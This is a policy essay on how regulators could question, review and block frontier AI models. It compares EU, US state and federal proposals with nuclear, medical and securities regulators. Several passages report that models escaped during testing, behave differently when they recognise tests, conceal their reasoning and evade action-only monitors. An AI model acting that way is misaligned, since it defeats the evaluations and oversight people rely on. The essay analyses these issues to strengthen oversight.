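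By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, also covers an open letter in which three civil society organizations urged the EU to move beyond requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also argued that the EU should be able to verify what companies tell it, since the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. At that point, the Commission had announced neither an Article 92 evaluation nor a fine.

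The Commission may not be able to demand answers about these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption covers the escapes. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts raised similar doubts in September. If they are right, a company could reply that the information is not necessary for assessing compliance. The argument is weaker where the model was already on the market, because its provider has continuing duties to assess and reduce risk.

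Older models are a further problem because providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models sold before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The AI Office also has few people to read the replies. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

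### What American officials can ask

None of the three state laws on frontier models sets up a procedure like the one in Article 91. The agencies that receive the confidential summaries can write to a developer, but the laws set no deadline for a reply and no penalty for not replying. The state attorneys general, who enforce the laws, can use subpoenas when they investigate a possible violation, but a subpoena is an excessive way to get a simple clarification.

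California's law bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer there could probably ignore an informal question but not answer it dishonestly. New York's office could go further by writing a question-and-answer procedure into its rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce set "procedures" for reports. These might also cover follow-up questions, although a developer could argue that the word refers only to how it files reports.

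An earlier federal proposal was more explicit. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful models report on their development, cybersecurity and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The draft rule gave companies 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and seven more for any clarification. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that the bureau also be able to request reports between the quarterly filings, in case of a sudden breakthrough. The rule never took effect. It relied on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

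In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) had proposed a fuller version of the same exchange, in which a developer reports to government and officials then decide how to respond. Officials can consult experts elsewhere in government or ask the developer for more information, for example about design decisions or how the organization works. They can also request or run further safety tests, or recommend changes to the rules.

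Under the proposal, only government receives details of how a developer builds and trains its models. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards also goes to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two categories overlap, because a description of a training method may also describe a safeguard. Developers could follow the proposal voluntarily or be required to by law. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, a developer that any such law would cover.

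### Nuclear, medical and financial regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends "requests for additional information" when its staff cannot finish reviewing a license application. Under its rules, the NRC may deny an application if the applicant does not answer within 30 days or another period it sets. Under NRC guidance, staff should explain the regulatory basis for each question, which helps prevent questions asked out of curiosity. This matters to applicants because they pay for the staff's time, at a standard rate of a little over $300 an hour.

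In January 2022, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) denied an application from Oklo, a company developing a small reactor, after almost two years of review. It said Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and about which parts of the plant mattered for safety. Oklo was free to apply again. The NRC could deny the application over missing information, without finding the reactor dangerous, because Oklo had to make the case for a license.

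Most moderately risky medical devices reach the American market after the company shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, but the clock stops when it formally requests additional information. If the company doesn't reply within 180 days, the FDA treats the application as withdrawn. Reviewers can settle smaller points by phone or email without stopping the clock. The 90 days exclude the time the company takes to reply to formal requests, which can make a slow review look fast, so the FDA also has a target for the average total time, including the company's time. That target is 112 days for recent applications.

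The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) comment letters are the closest parallel to a clarifying request. SEC staff must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. When a disclosure seems unclear or incomplete, they send a comment letter and usually ask for a reply within ten business days. The company may explain the disclosure, amend the filing or agree to improve future filings. The staff do not judge whether the company is a good investment. They publish the correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends. Larger companies must also disclose in their annual reports any significant comments that have been unresolved for more than about six months.

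Accounting researchers have studied whether the letters improve disclosure. Johnston and Petacchi (2017) found that about 17% of the reviews they examined led to an amended filing, and that investors seemed better informed afterward. Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson (2017) also found that companies improved their disclosures. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) found that companies changed their descriptions of business risks after the SEC questioned an industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers, even if they had received no such comment themselves.

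The SEC does not choose companies at random, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Cunningham and colleagues (2020) also found that after receiving a letter, companies relied less on accounting adjustments to make their earnings look better and more on changes to business decisions, which are harder for the SEC to challenge. An AI developer questioned repeatedly about one test might likewise improve that test and neglect others. None of these studies measured catastrophic risk, but the finding about rivals is encouraging for an AI regulator, which would have only a few companies to question.

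### When a company refuses to answer

In October 2025, Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and for its worldwide revenue. Ofcom added £100 a day for up to 60 days. The Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. 4chan, which is based in the United States, had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and its lawyer said it would not pay.

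A £26,000 fine would be negligible for a leading AI company. The 4chan case also shows that a fine can do little against a company with no staff or assets in the country imposing it. The EU has more leverage over the large American developers, because they sell to European customers and so have much more to lose.

A company can face a larger penalty for an inaccurate answer than for not answering. In March 2025, Ofcom fined the company behind OnlyFans about £1 million under an earlier law for misreporting a setting in its age checks. The company had said its software was set to challenge anyone who looked younger than 23, but the real setting was 20.

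### An invented exchange about "no meaningful uplift"

Suppose a developer writes in a risk report that its model gives "no meaningful uplift" to people trying to make biological weapons. "Uplift" means the extra help the model provides. An official sends the developer three questions.

| Question | An answer that supports the claim | An answer that weakens it | What the weaker answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
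| What would count as "meaningful," and compared with what? | A rise of 10 percentage points in success over people using a search engine, a limit set before the trial | No limit; the comparison was with people using the developer's previous model | The developer rewrites the sentence, and the official asks whether it has any comparison with people using no AI |
| What trial supports the claim? | 400 people, with the final model and its safeguards off | 40 people, with an earlier version and its safeguards on | The claim becomes "we did not detect uplift," and the official considers whether to demand a new trial |
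| Did any result or reviewer point the other way? | No, with the reviewers' full comments attached | One outside expert disagreed, and the developer left this out | The developer adds the objection, and the official reads its other summaries more skeptically |

In the smaller trial, 20 people used the model and 20 used a search engine to plan a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. Five succeeded with the model and three without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the usual approximation for its 95% uncertainty range is

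$$(\hat{p}_1-\hat{p}_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_1(1-\hat{p}_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat{p}_0(1-\hat{p}_0)}{n_0}}$$

where $\hat{p}_1$ and $\hat{p}_0$ are the success rates with and without the model, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the group sizes. This gives 10 points plus or minus about 25. The approximation is rough for such small groups, but the trial is clearly compatible with anything from no help to a great deal of help. The developer could truthfully write that it found no statistically significant uplift, and a reader might take that to mean there was none.

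Suppose 15% of each 200-person group succeeded in the larger trial. The range would then extend about 7 points either side of zero, which excludes the 10-point rise that the developer had defined as meaningful. The same sentence in the report would have good support, at least for the task and the people in the trial.

The developer might also reply that it does not know. For example, nobody may have recorded which version of the model the volunteers used. This answer is useful because the developer then has to find out or withdraw the claim. A refusal is less informative, since the developer might be hiding a bad result or protecting a harmless secret. The official learns from either response how much support the claim has, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

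### Deadlines and whether release should wait

The older regulators' deadlines range from ten business days to 180 days. For AI, 180 days would be far too long, since Anthropic publishes a new risk report every three to six months and an answer could arrive after the model had been replaced. Ten business days should be enough to look up a sample size, but a question that requires new analysis may need the 30 days in the 2024 draft rule. If every question has the same short deadline, developers will give superficial answers to the hard ones. It therefore makes sense for the official to set the deadline according to the question and grant extensions for stated reasons.

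Companies will object more strongly if release has to wait for the answer. An Article 91 request does not keep a model off the market, and the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is separate. The FDA's device process does hold back the product. Delaying release protects the public if the answer is alarming, but it also means that even trivial questions hold up the developer. It would not affect models that a developer uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. A compromise would be to hold a release only for questions that the official has marked in writing as bearing on a catastrophic risk, and only until a fixed date.

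### Repeated questions as an unofficial veto

A regulator with no power to block a model could still delay it by asking one question after another. If the agency takes $q$ days to write each set of questions and the developer takes $a$ days to answer, then $n$ rounds last

$$D = n(q+a)$$

days. With 15 days for the agency and 10 for the developer, four rounds take 100 days. If the clock stopped whenever the developer was working on an answer, official statistics would show only 60.

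A similar process applies when companies first sell shares to the public in the United States. By law, the registration document takes effect automatically 20 days after filing unless the SEC intervenes. But companies nearly always file a notice that postpones the date, then wait for SEC staff to finish asking questions, to avoid the risk of a formal order stopping the sale. The staff never judge the merits of the investment, but companies still treat their clearance as permission. During the federal shutdown of October 2025, when few staff were available to review filings, some companies let the 20 days pass and went public without clearance.

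Several rules would limit the delay that repeated requests can cause. They could require the agency to send its main questions in one letter and confine later ones to matters raised by the answers. They could also require it to give a legal basis for each question, as the NRC does, and to get a senior official's approval for a third round. A limit on the total time should include the days the developer spends answering as well as the agency's own, so that no delay goes uncounted. When the limit expires, the agency should have to accept the report as complete, record its remaining objections or use whatever formal power it has to stop the release.

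Under these rules, a developer could give evasive answers until the agency's time runs out. The agency therefore needs to be able to pause the time limit when an answer is plainly incomplete, provided the developer can quickly appeal to someone other than the official who asked the question.

### Trade secrets, leaks and public records

Developers worry that their answers will reach competitors. Kolt and colleagues propose sending commercially sensitive details only to government, and sometimes only to the part of government that needs them. The EU's July regulation requires the Commission's outside experts to keep information confidential and maintain security protocols. The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had contracts with the developer or any other provider during at least the previous 12 months.

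The EU protections have exceptions. A company that faces a possible fine has a right to see the evidence against it, which may include documents from other companies. Normally only its named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted versions, and these advisers may not pass them on. Under the same regulation, anyone who volunteers documents for such a case accepts that the accused company may gain access on these terms. A developer worried about a competitor might therefore be more cautious about volunteering information.

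Leaks are harder to guard against, because a government database of model weaknesses would attract spies and criminals. In 2016, hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole unpublished earnings announcements, which traders used to make more than $4 million. A stolen account of how to defeat a model's safeguards could do much more damage. The sensible response is to collect less, by having officials read the most dangerous material at the developer's offices or on an isolated computer and keep only a note of their conclusions. Many clarifying questions, such as how many people took part in a trial, need no dangerous detail.

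Answers could also become public through records laws. California exempts developers' internal-use summaries from its public-records law, but the exemption does not clearly cover later correspondence about them. Federal law protects trade secrets and confidential business information, though a company may still have to argue over particular documents. A new statute could explicitly exempt answers. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting system, because a duty to disclose test results might discourage some from testing rigorously. This protection should not cover false answers or harm for which the company would have been liable anyway.

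A complete exemption would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator asked good questions and whether the company answered them. The FDA's experience suggests that companies will not volunteer the missing information. Lurie and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2015) compared 61 FDA letters declining to approve new drugs with the companies' own announcements. The announcements reflected only 93 of the 687 statements in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who had taken the drug, but only one of the corresponding announcements mentioned this.

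The SEC's delayed publication is a better starting point. An AI regulator could publish its questions and a redacted version of the answers once the review ends, with a longer delay for details of safeguards that the developer is still repairing.

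## Checking the report or judging the risk

Once a developer has answered its questions, an agency still has to decide what to review. It can ask whether the developer has filed everything the law requires, whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions, or whether the public should have to bear the risk. For many reports the choice makes no difference, because a developer that tests carefully, finds little danger and reports its findings properly gives officials no reason to intervene on any of these grounds.

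The choice matters when a developer is candid about a serious danger. In a hypothetical case, a company files a complete and honest report on a new model it plans to release. The company estimates a 1% chance that, within a year, someone will use the model to start an epidemic that kills a million people. It calls this risk high but argues that the model will speed up medical research enough to justify releasing it.

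### One honest report under three standards

An official checking only for completeness would accept the report because nothing is missing. This kind of review is cheap, needs few experts and is hard to abuse, but the official would also have to accept the report if the estimate were 30%.

A reviewer of the reasoning would ask where the 1% comes from, whether the company's trials support it, and whether the company has left out contrary evidence. The claim about medical research needs the same scrutiny and may be less well supported, since developers' reports contain far more testing of dangers than of benefits. If the evidence supports both claims, the reviewer has to pass the report. The company's decision also depends on a view about how many expected deaths faster research can justify, and a reviewer who checks only evidence and logic has no basis for rejecting that view.

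A report can therefore be well reasoned even when the model it describes is unacceptable. METR's review of Anthropic's February chapter on automated research showed that a badly reasoned report can also describe a safe model.

In a merits review, the agency could agree with every figure in the report and still refuse to allow the release. A 1% chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Whether faster research makes up for that depends partly on facts, such as how many lives the research would save. It also depends on how much weight to give the worst outcome, and on whether a company may impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it. Governments already make similar judgments about dams and vaccines. The developer is badly placed to make them alone because it earns money from the release.

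### The four violations in Anthropic's framework

Anthropic has proposed a way to give an agency power over dangerous models without making officials the judges of danger. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) describes, as one possible approach, an agency that reads developers' system cards, risk reports and independent evaluations and looks for four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required documents.
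- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The last of these applies to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. For any violation, the agency could seek remedies from fines to a ban on deploying further models. Under an optional safeguard that Anthropic calls "cabined discretion," the agency could act only on these violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. Legislators could adopt this restriction alone or combine it with others, such as requiring the agency to go to court.

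Anthropic says it wants to avoid "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power," and there is a reasonable case for the restriction. Officials who could act on their own view of the risk might block a company they disliked and call it a safety judgment. Under the restriction, they would need a finding signed by someone outside the agency. An evaluator who has spent weeks with a model may also understand it better than the agency does. A developer has little basis for complaining of unfair treatment when its own staff found the danger.

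In the hypothetical case, the company called its risk high, so the agency could probably act under the fourth violation, though the words "as deployed" suggest that it might have to wait until the model was released. The company's argument about medical research would not protect it, because none of the four violations takes account of benefits. Under Anthropic's own policy, by contrast, Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks and then decides for itself whether to release. If Congress enacted the framework, an agency could, but would not have to, penalize Anthropic for a release that Anthropic had justified under its own rules.

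The weakness of this design is that a less candid company with the same model could avoid a ban by rating the risk "low" and hiring an evaluator who agrees. Its documents would be in order, so even if the agency's staff thought the danger obvious, they could do nothing unless they could fault the evaluator's independence, qualifications or access. The honest company could face a ban while its competitor kept selling. Williams and Freund saw a similar incentive in Anthropic's older policy, but here the incentive would be to avoid one word, "significant." Anthropic does not define it, and lawyers who know that it can lead to a ban will advise their clients to choose another.

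Poor reasoning is not clearly a violation either. Anthropic wants evaluators to comment publicly on a report's analytical rigor, but the list of violations does not include poor rigor. METR's criticism of the February chapter would probably not have allowed the agency to act. An official could argue that a badly reasoned report is not "completed" as required, since Anthropic also wants readers to be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information. Or the official could treat an evaluator's weak review as proof that the evaluator was unqualified. An agency that stretched the categories in either way would still be judging the risk, but less openly.

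Anthropic would like a government agency to become capable of doing the independent evaluations itself, perhaps eventually replacing private evaluators. If the agency's own finding then counted as the independent evaluation, a rule barring it from acting on its own assessment would have little effect.

A small fix would let the agency order a second evaluation, by an evaluator it chooses, whenever it can give written reasons for doubting the first. The agency would still act only on an outside evaluator's finding, but the developer would no longer control who that evaluator is.

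### Weighing benefits against risks in the July FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives separates two jobs. Every large frontier developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A very large developer would also retain a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The IVO's work would cover internal use as well as releases.

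An IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report at least every six months. It would send its findings to the company and the Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over the wording first. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. The Under Secretary could also require an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce a result.

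The IVO would apply a test that the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." A developer meets it if its safeguards ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. On the simplest reading, the model passes when

$$B > pH$$

where $B$ is the expected benefit, $p$ the probability of a catastrophe and $H$ the harm it would cause.

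The hypothetical company could try to do this calculation. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at a little over $13 million, so a million deaths would count as a loss of about $13 trillion. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $130 billion, and the model passes if its expected benefits are larger. But nobody can measure such a probability precisely. If it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the expected loss could be from $13 billion to $650 billion, and two careful IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions about whether the model passes.

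The benefits are just as hard to assess, because the definition does not specify whose benefits count, over what period, or compared with what. If a competitor already sells a model that is nearly as good, the new one may bring large benefits in total but add very little. The bill is clearer about the risks. An IVO would ignore the danger from information the public can already get elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model, so a developer could not dismiss dangerous instructions merely because a competitor's model also gives them.

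Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they have trial results for both, and the patients who might benefit are mostly the same ones who bear the risk. If an AI model helped to cause an epidemic, many of the victims might never have used it.

The test could also be lenient. The bill counts $1 billion in damage as catastrophic, but a model worth $20 billion to its users would pass even if it were certain to cause that much damage. A developer that passes also has no clear duty under the test to take further precautions, however cheap. If the benefits were $20 billion and the expected harm $5 billion, the model would pass with or without a $10 million safeguard that cut the expected harm to $1 billion. British health and safety law handles this better by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable." Congress could require both that the benefits outweigh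 the risk and that the developer add any safeguard that costs little for the protection it gives.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The consequences of a less urgent failure are unclear. The bill's section on IVOs sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation if a developer fails to retain an IVO, denies it access, misses a required report or misrepresents something important, but these penalties do not clearly apply to failing the test. The Under Secretary's regulations could make corrective action mandatory. Without such a rule, a developer might be able to publish an unfavorable assessment and carry on.

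Supporters see the lack of detail as an advantage. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, praises the bill for licensing IVOs instead of writing technical standards into law, because AI abilities and best practices change. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that competing IVOs will improve their methods and that the government can revoke the license of any whose work fails in practice.

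Revocation is a weak check on this kind of risk because catastrophes are rare. If an IVO wrongly approved a model with a 2% yearly chance of causing one, there would still be about a 90% chance that none had happened after five years ($0.98^5 \approx 0.90$). The Under Secretary could revoke a license before any disaster, for reasons such as obsolete methods or lost independence, but someone on the staff would have to notice the problem. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects IVOs from claims over catastrophes unless a victim can prove that willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

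Representative Trahan released a section-by-section summary of the revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still relies on IVOs and contains no binding federal safety standards. They do not mention whether an IVO would still weigh benefits against risks. This is worth checking in the final text because, without federal standards, the bill's definition of acceptable mitigation may be the only statement in law of how safe a model has to be.

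### Binding standards set by government

In September 2026, a coalition of 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders, asking Congress to have government, rather than the companies, set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. The signatories cited that summer's incidents and accounts from whistleblowers. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, including internally.

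A standard might, for example, forbid the release of a model that raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus by more than a fixed amount. The hypothetical company's argument about medical research would then be irrelevant, because only the size of the increase would matter. The company would also have less to lose by describing the risk candidly, since the limit would apply to a test result and not to the company's description, provided that someone else ran the test or could repeat it.

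The signatories did not propose what the standards should contain, which is the hardest part. Tests go out of date quickly, so King's point about flexibility is persuasive here, but it is mainly an argument against putting numbers in a statute. An agency could revise its own standards, and a rule that developers must test for dangerous abilities with safeguards off would remain useful as tests change.

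Some groups support both approaches. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that signed the letter, has also praised the July bill, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. A law could easily combine the two approaches by having IVOs apply government standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would do the testing.

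The table compares how each kind of review would treat the honest report and the overconfident one.

| Kind of review | Honest report: "high, but worth it" | Overconfident report: "low," and the evaluator agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Passes | Passes |
| Review of reasoning | Passes if the evidence supports it | Fails if the reviewer spots the gap |
| Merits review | Officials decide whether the trade is acceptable | Officials can reject the rating |
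| Four violations, with no action on the agency's own assessment | Agency can act | Agency can act only by faulting the evaluator or the process |
| July FRONTIER Act | Passes if the IVO thinks the benefits are larger | Passes, unless the Under Secretary orders another assessment and it goes the other way |
| Government standard | Depends on the test result | Fails if an independent test shows the model over the limit |

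### What outside reviewers of Anthropic's reports have found

Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's reports since the practice run in October 2025. METR and an internal team at Anthropic reviewed that first report and endorsed its overall risk rating, but both had doubts about some of the evidence and arguments. METR's objection to the February 2026 chapter was more serious.

Neither review changed a rating. Anthropic raised ratings in August 2026, but it attributed the increases to events and its own discoveries, including the cybersecurity incidents and the gap in its classifiers.

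One explanation is that the earlier ratings were right. Another is that reviewers who depend largely on a developer's evidence find it easier to criticize an argument than to establish a different answer. The record is too short to decide between them. It covers one company, which invited the scrutiny and had rated the risk as very low both times, so no reviewer has yet faced a report like the hypothetical one.

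The February review also suggests how much access matters. METR could support the rating because it had more than the report. A reviewer with only the report could only have called the rating unproven. Anthropic's framework would give evaluators the unredacted report, the company's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. The July bill would also give them access to records, staff and systems. An evaluator with that access could have noticed some problems that a developer had missed, such as a broken filter.

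### When the developer chooses its evaluator

METR does not take payment from AI companies for evaluating them, so its record may be a poor guide to how a paid evaluator would behave. A company with a choice of evaluators has an obvious interest in finding a lenient one. If each of $k$ evaluators would independently approve a model with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of them would is

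$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If five evaluators decide independently and each has a 30% chance of approving a model, the chance that at least one would approve it is 83%. A company that could learn the evaluators' views before choosing could usually find one to approve a model that most would reject. If an agency picked the evaluator at random, the chance of approval would be 30%. The difference between the two would be smaller in practice, because evaluators share methods and often agree.

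The best evidence that how auditors are assigned matters comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as meeting the pollution limits, and the plants they audited cut their emissions.

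The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Repeat measurements may have been important, and smoke is much easier to measure again than the probability of a catastrophe. An agency could still have a second team rerun an AI evaluator's tests, even if nobody could verify the overall rating.

Anthropic suggests several of the same measures. Agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. An industry-wide fund could pay evaluators, and rules could make them wait before taking jobs at AI companies. The July bill would require an IVO to prove its independence from the AI industry before getting a license, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs remained independent.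 But the developer would still choose its own IVO. The bill forbids a developer from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the audit's result, but leaves rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

Requiring strict independence would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they have worked for the companies that build them, and some still own shares. Demand for evaluators may also grow before any licensing system exists. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. With so little time, companies will probably turn to auditors they already know.

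### Whether the agency has the expertise

The government would still need experts if it relied on private evaluators. Before licensing an IVO under the July bill, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. An official who could not assess the risk of a frontier model would struggle to evaluate an IVO's method for doing so. The bill allows panels of outside experts to advise on licenses, which would help, but someone in the office would still have to choose the panel and weigh its advice.

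The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a warning for AI regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. After two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, an international panel of aviation regulators reviewed the certification. In 2019 it concluded that the FAA had known too little about the flight-control software involved in the crashes, and had been too little involved in the process, to assess Boeing's work independently.

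*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill creates the Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of its definitions, and that the Under Secretary would have to write rules on frameworks, licensing, assessments and much else. The section on company registration would let the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of the registration system. Reviewing reports and overseeing IVOs would need other funding.

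The Commerce Department already has some of the necessary expertise in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On June 25, 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte to put the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call, though Congress would have to provide the money separately. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would place the center under the Under Secretary for Standards and Innovation, whereas the July bill gives the review of reports to a new Under Secretary for AI Security. Unless Congress or the Secretary connected the two offices, the government's testers and its reviewers could work for different officials.

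A modest staff could review the reports. If six companies each filed two major reports a year, and five specialists spent six weeks on each, the work would take 360 person-weeks, or about eight full-time people. Reviewing system cards and responding to emergencies would add to that. Recruiting specialists would be harder, because developers also want to hire them and the agency would need to replace them as their knowledge went out of date. Checking reports for completeness takes far less expertise, so a small agency might start there while it hired people who could make harder judgments.

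### Evidence that is getting harder to trust

More expertise will not fix weaknesses in the evidence itself. Models sometimes behave differently when they notice that they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than it appears. Consider a reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency. A safe model always passes the test, and a dangerous one passes with probability $t$. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

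$$\frac{0.1\,t}{0.1\,t+0.9}$$

If a dangerous model would pass the test only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If a dangerous model would usually recognize the test and pass 90% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 9%. The developer could describe the result in the same words in both cases.

Models' written reasoning is also becoming less reliable for reviewers. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. Recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

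A completeness check would miss this problem, because a developer could include every required monitoring result even as those results became less informative. A reviewer who assessed the developer's reasoning could at least require it to show why its monitors still work, and lower confidence in any rating that depends on them. Anthropic's August argument about covert capabilities is an obvious candidate for this kind of review.

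Officials conducting a merits review would face the same difficulty, because a model might recognize the government's tests, not only the developer's. They could keep their tests secret and examine how the model behaves in real use, but they might still be unable to tell whether the risk is low. The law would then have to specify who has the burden of proof. Weak evidence would count against release if the developer had to show that its model is acceptably safe, but would allow release if the agency had to show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's fourth violation requires someone to find a significant risk, so a model would remain on sale if nobody could determine how dangerous it was.

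## Forms of power to stop a release

When officials cannot decide whether a model is safe, the developer can't release it if the law requires approval first, but can if the law allows release unless the government objects. For an office with few staff, the choice between these rules can matter more than the size of the fines.

None of the three state laws on frontier models gives an official a specific power to stop a dangerous model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, sums up the laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The examples of blocking power come from federal proposals, failed state provisions, Europe and China.

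### Approval before release

A licensing requirement makes it unlawful to release a model until the government approves it. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service, takes this form. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator would rely on IVOs for evaluations instead of testing models itself. In September, Schiff had argued that Congress should require independent monitoring for every company.

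Under a licensing system, the hypothetical company that estimated a 1% chance of a million deaths would have to persuade the regulator before it could sell anything. So would a company whose tests were inconclusive, even if its model was harmless.

A licensing rule has to set a deadline for the regulator's decision, because a company finds it harder to challenge a failure to decide than a written refusal. The rule also has to define "release", which is less simple than it seems.

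China already requires something close to a licence for public chatbots. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover anyone offering generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

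The registration procedure comes from an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms, which gives providers ten working days after launch to file. In practice, however, regulators expect a company to complete registration before opening a generative service to the public. They publish lists of registered services, and had listed 302 by the end of 2024.

Chinese officials mostly look for dangers other than catastrophic ones. Under a 2024 technical document, providers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 at random, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those drawn. The risks it lists mainly concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights. A model could pass while giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. China's experience shows that a government can run an approval process for hundreds of services,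 but it is weak evidence about whether officials can judge catastrophic risk.

### Release unless the government objects

Under a waiting period, the developer notifies the government and may release the model after a set time unless the government blocks it. A slow agency can therefore delay a release by no more than that set time.

In the weakest form, an agency can review a model before release but cannot block it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not stop deployment. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If developers submitted ten models in a quarter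 and CAISI could evaluate only six, four would come out without a completed evaluation. A developer worried about the result would have some reason to submit its model at a busy time.

American chemicals law shows how much it can matter what happens when a regulator does nothing. Until 2016, a company that wanted to make a new chemical notified the Environmental Protection Agency and could generally start after 90 days if the agency did not act. Congress then required the agency to make a finding on each new chemical before production starts, which turned the waiting period into something close to a licence requirement. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the agency usually missed the 90-day deadline. Under the old rules, such delays would have let unreviewed chemicals onto the market, but now they hold up safe chemicals along with dangerous ones.

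A mandatory test can resemble a licence without being one. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing program. A developer that deployed a model without meeting its obligations to the program would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to ObjectSecurity, a software company.

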